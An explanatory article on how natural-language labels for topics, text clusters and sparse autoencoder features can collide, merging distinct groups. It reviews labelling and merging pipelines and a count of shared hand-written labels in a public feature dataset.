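# How natural-language labels can merge distinct features and clusters found by unsupervised analysis

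## How features and clusters get their names

Unsupervised analysis looks for structure in data that nobody has sorted. A program divides the data, such as newspaper articles, survey answers or the internal numbers of a language model, into groups. A person or a language model then looks at each group and writes a few words to label it. There may be thousands or millions of groups, so most people who use the results read little besides the labels. A label collision occurs when two or more groups that the program separated get the same label, or labels that a reader cannot tell apart, so the reader mistakes them for a single group.

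### What the methods produce

A topic model finds themes in a collection of documents from the words alone. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) described the version that became standard. *Probabilistic topic models* (Blei, 2012) defines a topic as a probability distribution over a fixed vocabulary, which means that each topic gives every word a probability. The model assumes that each document mixes the topics in its own proportions and that each word comes from one topic. The probability of a given word in a document is therefore the sum, over all topics, of the topic's share of the document times the word's probability in that topic. An algorithm infers the topics and shares that probably produced the observed words.

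Blei fitted 100 topics to 17,000 articles from the journal *Science*. One topic gave high probability to "human", "genome" and "dna", and Blei printed "Genetics" above its word list. He kept the label in quotation marks, which is apt because the algorithm has no information about genetics or any other subject. He printed only numbers above the topics from the *Yale Law Journal*. The top words in topic 15 include "amendment", "speech" and "freedom", and those in topic 16 include "amendment", "constitution" and "legislative". A hurried reader could give both topics the same label, "constitutional law".

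Other tools group whole texts by their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *BERTopic* (2022) describes a pipeline that embeds each document, clusters the embeddings and then lists the characteristic words of each cluster. *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026), which uses the pipeline, gives the weight of a word *t* in a cluster *k* as

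weight(*t*, *k*) = (share of the words in *k* that are *t*) × log(*N* / number of documents that contain *t*),

where *N* is the number of documents in the collection. A word ranks high if it is frequent in the cluster and rare in the collection as a whole. Nothing in the formula compares a cluster with its nearest neighbour. If one cluster holds letters from people who want a mortgage and another holds letters from people who have fallen behind on theirs, "mortgage" will probably head both lists.

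A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on the inside of a language model. As the model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Single positions in that list, the neurons, mostly respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) reported evidence that patterns across many neurons, which it called features, make better units of analysis. An SAE looks for such patterns by rewriting the activations *x* as a sum:

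*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed vector, the decoder direction of one feature. Each *f* is how strongly that feature is active on the token, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards the SAE for a close match and for keeping nearly all the *f*s at zero. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied an SAE for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. This SAE turns 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features, and in SAEs of this type fewer than 1% are usually active at once. The output is a table of vectors with a rule for when each is active. At this stage, each feature is identified only by a number, such as 13256.

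### The naming step

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for naming features, and its steps are typical. They ran ten million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. In one large SAE, 15% of the features were never active in that sample, so there was nothing to base their names on. For each remaining feature, they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens with double angle brackets and noted the strength of each activation. They gave these to an explainer, the language model Llama 3.1 70B, with a prompt that asked for the common pattern and included the instruction "Keep your interpretations short and concise." The explainer returned labels such as "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence". The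 team estimated the cost at $200 per million features.

Naming a topic or text cluster is much like naming a feature, except that the evidence is usually a list of top words, perhaps with a few representative documents. In both cases, there is no correct label to check against. Kim and colleagues note that different explainers often write contradictory labels for the same feature.

Some pipelines therefore add a scoring step. The detection score measures how well a language model, given only the label, picks out the texts on which the feature is active. Given a label about the "tight end" position in American football, the model should pick a sentence about the player Rob Gronkowski but not one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

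The label then goes into a database. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes the site as a public store of features, activations and labels (which it calls explanations). The site offers a search over 50 million features and other vectors by the similarity of a query to the label text. A researcher who types in a word therefore finds features whose labels resemble it and misses relevant features with other labels. *The Residual Stream*, Neuronpedia's newsletter, says automatic labels are appealing because people can grasp a feature quickly, without reading its strongest examples. It also concedes that the labels are wrong "many times".

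### Where distinctions get lost

A feature's label depends heavily on which examples the explainer receives. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, one of the site's labelling methods, supplies only the tokens and texts with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B whose strongest examples nearly all contain "buffer", but which is also active on "buffet", "Buffy" and the footballer Buffon across its full range of activations. The explainer wrote a label about things that separate or protect when given the strongest examples, and a scorer using that label reached 74% accuracy on detection. A label written from examples across the whole range mentioned the other "buff" words, and accuracy with it was 93%. If the SAE had also contained a feature only for buffers, the narrow label would have suited both features.

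Adding weaker examples does not reliably help. For another feature in the same model, the explainer produced a clear label about food and leftovers from the strongest examples alone, with a detection accuracy of 89%. With examples from the whole range, it produced a vague label about tokens near prepositions and articles, and accuracy fell to 54%, barely better than guessing. The vague label would fit many other features about equally poorly.

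Explainers also label one feature or cluster at a time. If forty other features respond to plural nouns, the explainer's input doesn't show this, so nothing prompts it to mention how this feature differs from the others. A person naming fifty topics can at least remember having already used a phrase.

Short labels make distinct features easier to merge, because they can name a subject but have little room to qualify it. The *np_max-act* method forces the explainer to be concise, but people also write short labels without being made to. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined a public set of hand-written feature labels and found an average length of 2.98 words.

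Scoring should catch some of these losses, but it usually uses inactive texts drawn at random. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, illustrated the problem with a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", so the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. EleutherAI's detection test used twenty random inactive texts per feature. If one text in 500 contains "stop", there is a 96% chance that none of the twenty does, and the broad label passes without a mistake. EleutherAI and Paulo and colleagues suggested drawing harder test cases from features with similar decoder directions.

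### What makes two groups distinct

Giving two items the same label loses information only if the items differ. Two topics differ if they give words different probabilities, and two clusters differ if they contain different documents. Features have more properties to compare.

The obvious way to compare two features is by the texts on which they are active. McCann measures this overlap by dividing the number of texts on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is, so 1 means complete overlap and 0 means none. A separate test is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, which is 1 when both features push the activations the same way and 0 when the directions are at right angles. This test is useful because two features that are active on the same tokens can still push the activations in different directions.

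An ordinary SAE belongs to a single layer, so McCann also counts features with the same label in different layers as distinct parts of the model. They are distinct parts, but being in different layers is weaker evidence that they differ in meaning, because a later layer may carry forward what an earlier one computed.

Features can also differ in how they affect the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation, though the texts that activate it have no simple description. EleutherAI found a feature in Pythia, a small open model, that is active on function words and punctuation and promotes "she" and "her". An explainer given only the texts that activate this feature would probably give it the same label as any other punctuation feature. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, a variant of its labelling method, also gives the explainer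 the ten tokens that a feature most promotes.

### Four situations that the labels can hide

A small SAE might have six features for weather, where feature 1 is active on rain in forecasts and feature 2 on rain in stories about the past. If the explainer labels both "rain", this is a label collision. The label is true of each feature, but a reader can't tell from it which feature it refers to, or that there are two.

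Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the error of treating two things as one because they share a name. Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*, trace it to Edward Thorndike in 1904. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give the example of two personality measures that are both called "orderliness", one based on statements like "I do unexpected things" and the other on statements like "I can never find anything".

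Feature 3 is active only on hail, but its label is "weather". This label is over-broad, meaning that it is true of the group's members and also of much outside the group. It can mislead even if no other feature shares it, since a reader will expect feature 3 to be active on fog. Over-broad labels and collisions often occur together, as with "rain", which is too broad for feature 1. But a collision can occur without an over-broad label when two features are active on exactly the same texts and differ only in direction or effect. A description of those texts can then be exact and still fail to distinguish the features.

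Feature 4 is active on both snow and chess openings. It is polysemantic, meaning that a single dictionary entry covers several unrelated things. McCann treats label collision as the reverse case. If feature 4's strongest examples all concern snow, its label will be "snow", with no mention of chess. A wider sample of the feature's own examples might reveal the chess openings, but comparing it with its neighbours would not.

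Features 5 and 6 are both active on "thunder", one in some texts and the other in the rest, and nobody can find a rule that decides which. Both get the label "thunder", so they look like the pair of rain features, but the split between the thunder features is arbitrary. A reader who merges these two loses no difference in meaning and may be better off, since neither feature covers thunder by itself.

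Kim and colleagues call such cases incoherent splitting, and one of the three interpretability researchers who tried their system found one. Feature 13143 was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and feature 13256 was active on "state". The first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state". Each label was accurate for its own feature, and the researcher noticed the problem only when reading the two sets of examples side by side. Whether the split is incoherent is debatable, because "state" is a sensible thing for a feature to respond to. But the exception in feature 13143 is odd, and a reader of its label would have no reason to suspect it.

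It is uncertain how common such splits are. The three researchers put 57, 18 and 42 of the 16,384 features in this class, with a classifier extending their judgments to pairs they had not read. Those counts may well be too low, because the three sessions recovered only 23% to 44% of the incoherent splits in a reference set that one member of Kim's team compiled with the help of a language model.

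## Naming the topics and clusters found in collections of text

Text analysts have been generating topic labels automatically since at least 2007. *TopicTag* (Wanna, Solovyev and colleagues, 2024) gives three criteria for a good label. Relevance means the label fits the meaning of the topic and of its most representative documents. Coverage means the label covers as much of the topic as possible and applies, at least at a high level, to every document in it. Discrimination means readers can tell the topics apart by their labels.

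A label collision is a failure of discrimination, and it can happen even when a label does well on relevance and coverage. In the earlier example, "mortgages" is relevant to both clusters and covers every letter, but it doesn't distinguish one cluster from the other. Improving coverage can make discrimination worse, because the easiest way to cover a few stray documents is to choose a broader word, which is more likely to fit the neighbouring topic as well.

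Wanna and colleagues credit the criteria to a 2016 paper by Xiaojun Wan and Tianming Wang, who labelled topics with sentences taken from the documents. An older method comes from Qiaozhu Mei, Xuehua Shen and ChengXiang Zhai. As Khandelwal (2025), in *Using LLM-Based Approaches to Enhance and Automate Topic Labeling*, describes it, their 2007 paper compares the word probabilities of a topic with those of a candidate label and looks for the label with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. The standard form of that quantity is

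divergence = sum over all words *w* of *p*(*w* | topic) × log [*p*(*w* | topic) / *p*(*w* | label)].

It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows as they differ more. The sum does not include other topics, so by itself it rewards only relevance, and two similar topics could easily have the same best label. But *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (Murray, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2007 paper among methods that generally favour terms that are frequent in one cluster and rare elsewhere. Automatic labelling therefore seems to have involved some comparison between topics from the start.

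### Scoring a label against its own topic

It is easier to say that a label should distinguish its topic from the others than to test whether it does. Wanna and colleagues divided more than 34,000 abstracts about knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between things) into 28 topics and had language models label them. Members of the team then rated a sample of the labels from one to five, for relevance only. The label "Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification" earned a 4 for a topic that experts had called "Graph Embeddings". The experts had called another topic "Applications and Use Cases of GNNs" (graph neural networks). Someone looking for that second topic would probably open the first, but a rater who judges one label at a time has no reason to give the label a lower score.

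Khandelwal proposed an automatic measure with the same limitation. It computes the cosine similarity between each document's embedding and that of its topic's label, then averages over all documents in the collection, so each topic is weighted by its number of documents.

The measure cannot detect a collision, and it can even score a shared label higher than separate ones. Suppose "mortgages" has a similarity of 0.40 to the letters in both mortgage clusters, while "applying for a mortgage" and "missed mortgage payments" each have a similarity of 0.38 to the letters in their own cluster and 0.30 to those in the other. The shared label then scores 0.40 and the separate labels 0.38. Subtracting each label's similarity to the other cluster would reverse the order, giving 0 for the shared label and 0.08 for the separate ones.

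Results on 2,225 BBC news articles suggest that the measure is also an unreliable guide to coverage. Khandelwal tried four ways of choosing which documents to give the explainer. Choosing documents from each topic's largest subtopic scored highest, at 0.120. Choosing one document from each subtopic represents the topic more fully but scored 0.085. For a topic about drug tests in sport, one selection produced the label "Sprinters' Drug Test Dilemma" and another produced "Doping Bans in Professional Tennis", so two labels that look distinct can describe the same topic.

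### Finding the cluster from the names alone

Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering*, ran a test in which similar labels count against a clustering. They used seven sets of Twitter bios, which are users' short descriptions of themselves. They had collected the bios with political keywords such as "Trump" and "Midterm", and each set held about 21,600 to 41,900 of them. A Gaussian mixture model, which treats the embeddings of the bios as a fixed number of overlapping clouds, assigned each bio to a cluster. They repeated this for each set with every number of clusters from 2 to 50, which gave 343 clusterings. A language model, Gemini Pro, named the clusters. For comparison, it also named groups of bios chosen at random.

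Gemini Pro then acted as scorer. Given the full list of cluster names and one bio, it had to choose the name of the cluster that the bio came from. It did this for 1,000 bios from each clustering. Because the list included the names of all the other clusters, a name that also suited another cluster could lead to a wrong answer.

Accuracy fell as the number of clusters rose, partly because random guesses are right half the time with two names but only 2% of the time with fifty. Miller and Alexander therefore also computed adjusted mutual information, which measures the agreement between the true names and the chosen ones after correcting for chance. For the real clusters, it peaked at around 20 clusters and then slowly declined, while for the random groups it kept rising. At high cluster counts the two were about equal, though outliers may have inflated the average for the random groups.

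To pick the best number of clusters, they calculated how many standard deviations better the real clusters scored than the random groups on each measure, and ranked the 49 cluster counts by that margin. The margin in mutual information was largest with few clusters, and the margin in accuracy was largest with many. They plotted the two rankings, found that the lines crossed several times between 16 and 22 clusters, and proposed that range as a "Goldilocks zone".

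This is weak support for the exact range. Two rankings that run in opposite directions must cross somewhere, and perfectly opposite ones would cross at 26, the midpoint of the range tested, in any dataset. The crossing might well have moved if the test had gone up to 100 clusters. The peak in mutual information near 20 is better evidence that the names stopped capturing the added distinctions between clusters at about that point, at least for these bios and this language model.

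The more useful result for label collisions concerns individual bios. Miller and Alexander fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether the scorer chooses correctly. With rounded coefficients, and leaving out small adjustments for the dataset, it is

log-odds of a correct choice = −0.90 + 8.20*c* − 4.96*r* − 2.62*cr* − 0.028*K*,

where *c* is the cosine similarity between the bio and the right name, *r* is its similarity to the closest wrong name and *K* is the number of clusters. Take a bio with *c* = 0.40 and ten clusters. If the closest wrong name has a similarity of 0.20, the formula gives a 71% chance of a correct choice. If a rival name rises to 0.35, the chance drops to 50%, although the right name is exactly as good as before. With fifty clusters and the same similarities, it is 25%. So whether a name works depends partly on the names of the other clusters.

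However, the experiment misses the most obvious collisions, where two clusters have the same or nearly the same name. An answer counted as correct if it was fewer than four character edits away from the right name, to allow for stray symbols and misspellings. If two clusters had the same name, the scorer would get credit for that name whichever cluster the bio came from. It would also get credit for answering "Mothers" when the right name was "Fathers", since the names are two edits apart.

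A formula that Miller and Alexander borrow from research on colour words, but do not apply directly in the experiment, could measure this loss. It gives the information that names carry about clusters as

*I* = sum over clusters *m* and names *w* of *p*(*m*) × *q*(*w* | *m*) × log₂ [*q*(*w* | *m*) / *q*(*w*)],

where *p*(*m*) is the share of bios in cluster *m*, *q*(*w* | *m*) is the probability that *m* gets the name *w*, and *q*(*w*) is how often *w* occurs overall. Four equally large clusters with four different names give 2 bits. If two of them share a name, the total falls to 1.5 bits, so the collision has cost half a bit per bio. The formula treats near-synonyms as fully distinct, though, and for those a test with a reader is still necessary.

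Murray and colleagues ran such a test with people. They took 15,000 papers from each of four fields, including plant biology and artificial intelligence, and aimed for about 100 clusters per field. An annotator saw a cluster's most frequent journals and most-cited papers, then chose between the cluster's own label and three labels from random clusters in the same field. When a language model had written the labels, annotators chose correctly for 78% to 90% of the clusters, depending on the field, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With older-style labels, which were strings of twelve distinctive terms, they chose correctly for 70% to 94%.

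The paper's authors did the annotation themselves and found the technical material hard: two of them agreed on only 38 of 50 plant-biology clusters. But because the wrong answers were chosen at random, the task was a lenient test of whether similar labels could be told apart. If a cluster has one close neighbour among about 100, that neighbour's label appears among the three wrong answers only about 3% of the time. A field could therefore contain many pairs of indistinguishable labels, and the annotators would rarely see both labels in a pair.

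### Merging topics by their labels

Some pipelines merge topics that get similar labels, so the labels change the result of the analysis as well as describing it.

Wang, Abdellatif and colleagues (2026), in *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates*, compared Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, with three conservative forums on Reddit. They fitted 60 topics to 250,000 posts from 2022, then reduced these to 37. The explainer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled one topic at a time from its ten top keywords and twenty most representative posts. For each, it returned a label of two to five words, a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a short rationale.

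To decide which topics to merge, Wang and colleagues measured how much topics overlapped in keywords and representative posts, checked this overlap against the labels, and asked the language model whether the topics captured the same theme. They give no threshold for any of these checks and no rule for combining them. The only merge they describe joined two clusters about "Vulgar Political Insults". They deleted the other 22 missing topics, of which six had fewer than 700 posts and sixteen had the label "Mixed / Multiple Themes" with a confidence below 0.3.

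Those sixteen topics are also a label collision, because the explainer was instructed to use that phrase for noisy topics. Some were probably junk. But many of the small or incoherent topics came from one of the two Truth Social samples, the one drawn from users outside Trump's network of followers. Wang and colleagues note that filtering them out gave the other sample a larger share of what remained.

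The merged topic shows how a shared label can hide differences between clusters. Most topics in the final list have ten keywords, but this one has twenty, which read like two lists of ten placed end to end. The first half mixes swear words with conversational filler such as "guy", "lol", "oh" and "yeah". The second half has "stupid", "idiot", "clown" and "moron", along with "aoc", the initials of the Democratic politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. If the list divides there, one cluster held a lot of casual swearing and the other held mockery of opponents. The shared label, "Vulgar Political Insults", fits the second cluster much better than the first.

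Wang and colleagues use the merged topic to argue about moderation. The largest forum, r/Conservative, supplied 14% of the topic's posts, against 33% from r/conservatives and 30% from r/Republican. They infer that r/Conservative probably enforces civility more strictly and that hostility there moves into a milder topic, "Left-Wing Criticism", where the forum supplied 45% of the posts. They may be right, but a simple filter for swear words would also lower the forum's share of the merged topic, and it would still allow insults such as calling a politician a clown. Reporting each forum's share of the two original clusters would help distinguish these explanations. They had also scored posts for insults and general toxicity, so they could have compared the clusters on those scores before merging them.

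Merging is the main step of the method in *LLM-Assisted Topic Reduction for BERTopic on Social Media Data* (Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2025). After BERTopic finds the topics, a language model receives a list of them, each represented by either ten keywords or a generated label. The model selects the two topics that overlap most, the program merges them and updates the list, and the process repeats until a preset number of topics remains. In one example, this reduced 48 topics from Trump's tweets to 25. Because the target is fixed, merging continues even if the closest remaining pair has little in common.

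They tried four language models on three collections of tweets and compared the results with a standard baseline, getting fewer topics by raising the minimum cluster size. They measured coherence, which is higher when a topic's top words tend to occur together, and diversity, which is the share of distinct words among the top words of all topics. Diversity was almost always higher than the baseline. Coherence was usually higher for Trump's tweets and tweets about Covid-19, but for tweets about cyberbullying it was lower with every model.

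Neither measure shows whether a merge joined topics that should have stayed separate, and merging tends to raise diversity either way. Two topics that share six of their ten top words have 14 different words out of 20, a diversity of 0.70. After a merge, the new topic's ten top words are all different, so diversity is 1. The score is the same whether the old topics were duplicates or two sides of a dispute that used the same vocabulary.

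*TopicMerge* (Raffel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model more information. It deliberately splits a collection too finely, into 80 small clusters, and an explainer writes a label and a longer description for each from 32 varied documents. The model then decides whether to merge each pair of neighbouring clusters. It receives the labels and descriptions of the pair, of the three nearest other clusters and of five more distant ones, but none of the documents. A merge requires two positive answers. The program relabels the merged clusters and repeats the process until the model approves no more merges.

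The decision depends partly on the surrounding clusters. Raffel and colleagues note that "Soccer" and "Basketball" might not look like a single topic until "Baseball" appears nearby and the model infers "Sports". On a set of Wikipedia articles, removing this context lowered the adjusted Rand index from 0.71 to 0.63. The index is based on how often the program and human annotators agree about whether two documents belong together, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

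The pipeline also calculates how thoroughly two clusters' documents mix in the embedding space. If they mix well, the split was probably artificial. But the pipeline uses this number only to decide which approved merges to carry out first, so it can still merge two clusters that are cleanly separated in the embedding space if their descriptions sound alike.

Raffel and colleagues' evaluation is stronger than one based on coherence and diversity, because it compares the result with categories that people assigned. TopicMerge's index was 0.71 on the Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.66 for the best earlier method, and 0.42 compared with 0.40 on summaries of bills in the US Congress. Merging clusters from two human categories lowers the index, but merging two distinct clusters within one category generally raises it, because there were only 15 categories for 15,242 articles and 21 for 8,024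 bills. The result shows that the language model can rebuild a coarse scheme, but not that it keeps the fine distinctions that the first clustering found.

*Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (Islam, 2026) first merges clusters of posts about veganism if their summaries are similar enough. It then groups labels whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.85 and has a language model write one label for each group. Finally, the model reads the posts and assigns each to one of the remaining labels. The labels now define the groups, so if two distinct clusters ended up under one label, the boundary between them is lost.

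### When a merge is right

There is still a good case for merging clusters, because clustering programs often split short, noisy texts into far more topics than a reader would recognise. Islam points out that clusters can share a theme and differ only in superficial wording. A program that groups posts by the words they contain will readily separate "plant-based" from "vegan". In Wang and colleagues' tests, a score combining coherence and diversity was highest with relatively few topics and fell as the number grew. Reporting 60 topics when 20 of them are near-copies is no more careful than reporting 40. Near-copies also divide the evidence for a major theme, making it look like several minor ones.

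Redundant topics and distinct topics with poor labels look the same to anyone who reads only the labels, so telling them apart requires going back to the texts. One check is to set aside some texts from both clusters, show an explainer the rest of the two clusters together, and have it write the most contrasting labels it can. A person or a scorer then uses those labels to sort the texts that were set aside. This is the bios test with only two names to choose from. If the sorting is no better than chance, the explainer has found no difference it can express in words, and readers of the labels lose very little if the clusters are merged. If the sorting is right 90% of the time, the original labels were at fault and the clusters should probably stay separate.

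Even when a sorting test fails, the clusters may still differ in a way that nobody has put into words. Comparing them on the variables the study is about, such as platform, date or toxicity, can show whether merging them could change a finding. Rerunning the topic model with another random seed also helps, because a split that doesn't recur was probably an accident of the first run. These checks need the original clusters, so it makes sense to store them even when the published list shows only the merged ones. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Janssens and colleagues report a check of this sort.

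### Naming similar clusters side by side

If the clusters are distinct, they can be given better names instead of being merged. Toponymy, a software library for naming clusters of text, has a step for this. Its documentation gives an example with 8,457 titles of papers on category theory, a branch of mathematics. The program finds clusters at four levels of detail, with 226 at the finest and 6 at the broadest. For each of the 226, the explainer receives about sixteen distinctive phrases and eight sample titles, but no information about the other clusters.

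This first pass called three clusters "Advanced Category Theory Topics" and two others "Category Theory: Advanced Topics and Applications", names that fit almost any paper in the collection. Exact duplicates made up only 2% of the 226 names. When the program compared the embeddings of the names, it found 13 sets that were too similar, such as "Braided Monoidal Category Theory" and "Braided Category Theory". These sets contained 29 names, or 13% of the total. Some of the 29 were arguably distinct enough already, but a search for identical names alone would have missed most of the rest.

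For each set, the explainer then receives the phrases and sample titles of all the clusters together and is told to write names that distinguish them. The three clusters that had shared a name became "Advanced Topics in Derived Geometry and Topologies", "Relative Categories and Exact Completions" and "Measurable and Cellular Category Theory", which a reader can at least tell apart. The program makes a second pass only if some name still occurs more than twice, so two clusters can still end up with the same name.

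A name can be distinct without being informative. One cluster in the example was called "Algebraic Structures and Their Extensions", and seven of its eight sample titles mention racks or quandles, two closely related kinds of algebraic structure. When asked for a different name, the explainer produced "Higher Coverings and Extensions in Algebraic Structures". This no longer resembles the neighbouring cluster's name, but it leaves out the most obvious fact about the cluster, so a mathematician looking for work on quandles would still pass over it.

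The length of a name also affects how informative it is. The program requests names of 8 to 15 words at the finest level and much shorter ones at higher levels. Two of the six broadest clusters were named "Categorical Theory" and "Advanced Categorical Structures", which convey almost nothing in a collection entirely about category theory.

Murray and colleagues point out that a label can suit its own cluster and still be wrong for the set as a whole. They call the missing property across-label validity. After a language model has labelled every cluster, their program checks for identical labels and vague ones. To test for vagueness, it embeds each label and a one-sentence summary of each cluster. A label passes only if it is more similar to its own cluster's summary than to any other. Two clusters with the same label can't both pass, because the label can't be closer to each summary than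 to the other. Khandelwal's measure leaves out this kind of comparison. Researchers have built scores related to Murray's check for SAE features.

When a label fails, the program prompts the explainer for a new one and lists the rejected label as one to avoid, for up to ten rounds. Unlike Toponymy, it does not show the explainer the competing clusters. Without information about how the clusters differ, the explainer could respond with a synonym, which the check for vagueness would then have to catch.

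Few labels needed replacing. Before any correction, an average run produced at most one duplicate per field and even fewer vague labels, probably because the explainer's evidence already compared each cluster with the others. It included the twelve terms that were most frequent in the cluster and rarest elsewhere. With one such term, the model labelled a cluster "Arabidopsis Genetics", after a small plant that geneticists often study. With four, it wrote "Arabidopsis Salt Stress Response Mechanisms". When Murray and colleagues gave the model only the titles of the three most-cited papers, the number of vague labels rose to between 2 and 6 per run. In one cancer cluster, the distinctive terms concerned heart failure and other heart problems, but the most-cited papers did not. The model labelled this cluster "Targeted Epigenetic Oncology" from the titles alone and "Onco-Cardiology" from all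 the evidence.

Naming clusters by how they differ can invent a distinction, which is the opposite risk to merging. The prompt in Toponymy calls for a new list without duplicates, so the explainer will offer a difference even between two clusters that a program split arbitrarily. The documentation shows that the new names differ but does not test whether they are accurate. In one set, "Categorical Methods in Algebraic Geometry" became "Categorical Methods for Differential Geometry", which is a different branch of mathematics, so at least one of the two names must have been misleading. Having someone sort unseen titles by the new names would expose invented distinctions, just as it exposes bad merges.

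## 722 hand-labelled features that share 235 labels

Experts who label features by hand also reuse labels. In May 2026, McCann counted how often this happened among 722 features from two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The features and labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025). McCann calls them the largest public set of human-annotated SAE features.

McCann treated two labels as the same only if their text matched exactly. All the features with a given label form a collision cluster. The 722 features had 235 different labels. Of these features, 129 had a unique label, and the other 593 (82.1%) shared 106 labels. The largest collision cluster, "plural nouns", contained 101 features, or about one in seven.

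### How the features got into the set

Marks and colleagues wanted to explain how a model performs particular tasks, so they looked for the features that most affected its answers rather than a typical sample to label. They called the resulting network of features and connections a circuit.

Four of the tasks tested subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", a model should prefer "does" to "do", because the subject is "athlete". Marks and colleagues wrote pairs of texts that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They then measured the gap between the log probabilities of the two verb forms. A feature's effect is the change in that gap when its activation in one text is replaced by its activation in the other. Computing this separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimated it as

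effect ≈ (change in the gap per unit of activation) × (activation in the second text − activation in the first).

They kept the features whose average effect exceeded a threshold. They chose the thresholds by hand to keep the number of features to label manageable.

This procedure largely explains why there are 101 "plural nouns" features. A feature that is equally active in the singular and plural texts has an effect of zero, because the second factor is zero. The agreement tasks therefore select features that respond in some way to grammatical number. In Pythia's circuit for sentences like the one about the athlete, 48 of the 86 nodes are features that detect the number of a noun. The circuit for another task, which used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", shared more than 85% of its features with the first.

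The formula also shows that some of the other descriptions are incomplete. Marks and colleagues describe some features in the circuits as detecting the start of a relative clause. To have been selected, these features must have been more active with one form of the subject than with the other in at least some sentences, which a reader would not expect from that description.

Other labelled features came from a classifier that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. Its circuits contained 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma, and many of the Pythia features detect gendered pronouns or names. A few more circuits covered behaviours such as continuing a numbered list. Features from these tasks probably share labels too.

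The 722 labelled features are roughly one in 2,600 of the SAEs' features. Marks and colleagues used 19 SAEs for Pythia, with 32,768 features each, and 78 for Gemma, with 16,384 each, for a total of about 1.9 million features. The 82.1% describes features that matter for a few tasks and does not estimate the rate in the full dictionaries.

It is hard to say whether a random sample would have a higher or lower rate. Marks and colleagues asked volunteers from an online group of machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of Pythia features from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8, the top features from an agreement task 62.3, and those from the biography task 81.5. Features that are harder to interpret might get vague labels that fit many of them, but they might also get unusual labels that are unlikely to be repeated. A random sample would also cover more subjects, which should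 reduce repetition.

Without the largest cluster, "plural nouns", 492 of the remaining 621 features (79%) still share a label. But this calculation includes all the other features that the same tasks selected.

### What the labels were for

The experts also had little reason to make each label unique. On their project page, Marks and colleagues say they labelled each feature and then condensed the features into groups by function. The saprmarks code repository describes the labels as mainly an input to the program that draws the circuits. In the preprint, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) printed full diagrams in which they labelled every feature without merging similar ones. Shared labels help readers of these diagrams see at a glance which features do the same kind of job.

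The biography task shows that a label collision can do little harm. Marks and colleagues trained the classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could do well by detecting gender. They then inspected the 67 features in Pythia's circuit, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and set those to zero. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy at identifying profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. If ten of the 55 features had shared the label "female names", the result would have been the same, because the researchers would have removed all ten.

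Shared labels are a bigger problem for someone who needs a particular feature. A researcher who wants to steer the model to write "are" instead of "is" has 101 candidates labelled "plural nouns". Some may push the model directly towards plural verbs, while others may only pass information to later layers, and the researcher can't tell which are which from the label.

### What "plural nouns" leaves out

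The 101 features come from 18 places in the models, which McCann's abstract calls layers, and from four kinds of component. The model first looks up the token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers. Each layer then applies attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream.

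A "plural nouns" feature in the embeddings can't depend on context, because the model has not yet processed any. It must respond in the same way to "walks" in "the walks were long" and in "she walks home". A feature in a later layer can respond only to the noun. If both features had the same label, a reader would expect them to behave the same way.

Features in early layers are also likely to be narrower than their labels imply. Marks and colleagues found that components in these layers typically process specific tokens. They ignored the first third of each circuit when testing on new sentences, because those sentences did not contain the same words. A feature that responds to "managers" and "teachers" may well be inactive on "secretaries", in which case "plural nouns" would be too broad a label for it.

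In later layers of Gemma, Marks and colleagues found features that track the number of a whole noun phrase (NP). One of these, feature 13561 in the residual stream of layer 12, is active throughout phrases whose main noun is plural, but not on a singular phrase inside them. In "the secretaries near the car", it should be active on "secretaries" and "near" but not on "the car". An ordinary plural-noun feature would be active only on "secretaries". Marks and colleagues labelled feature 13561 an "NP number tracker", which shows that they could describe such a difference when it mattered to their explanation.

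Features can also look alike because they promote the same output. In one group of texts, Pythia correctly predicted the word "to" before a verb. Marks and colleagues note that the group at first seemed to reflect a single mechanism, but the circuit contained two. One feature promotes "to" after words that can come directly before it, as in "They were excited to". Another is active on the object of a verb or preposition, as in "They asked us to". A label such as "predicts 'to'" would fit both features without distinguishing them.

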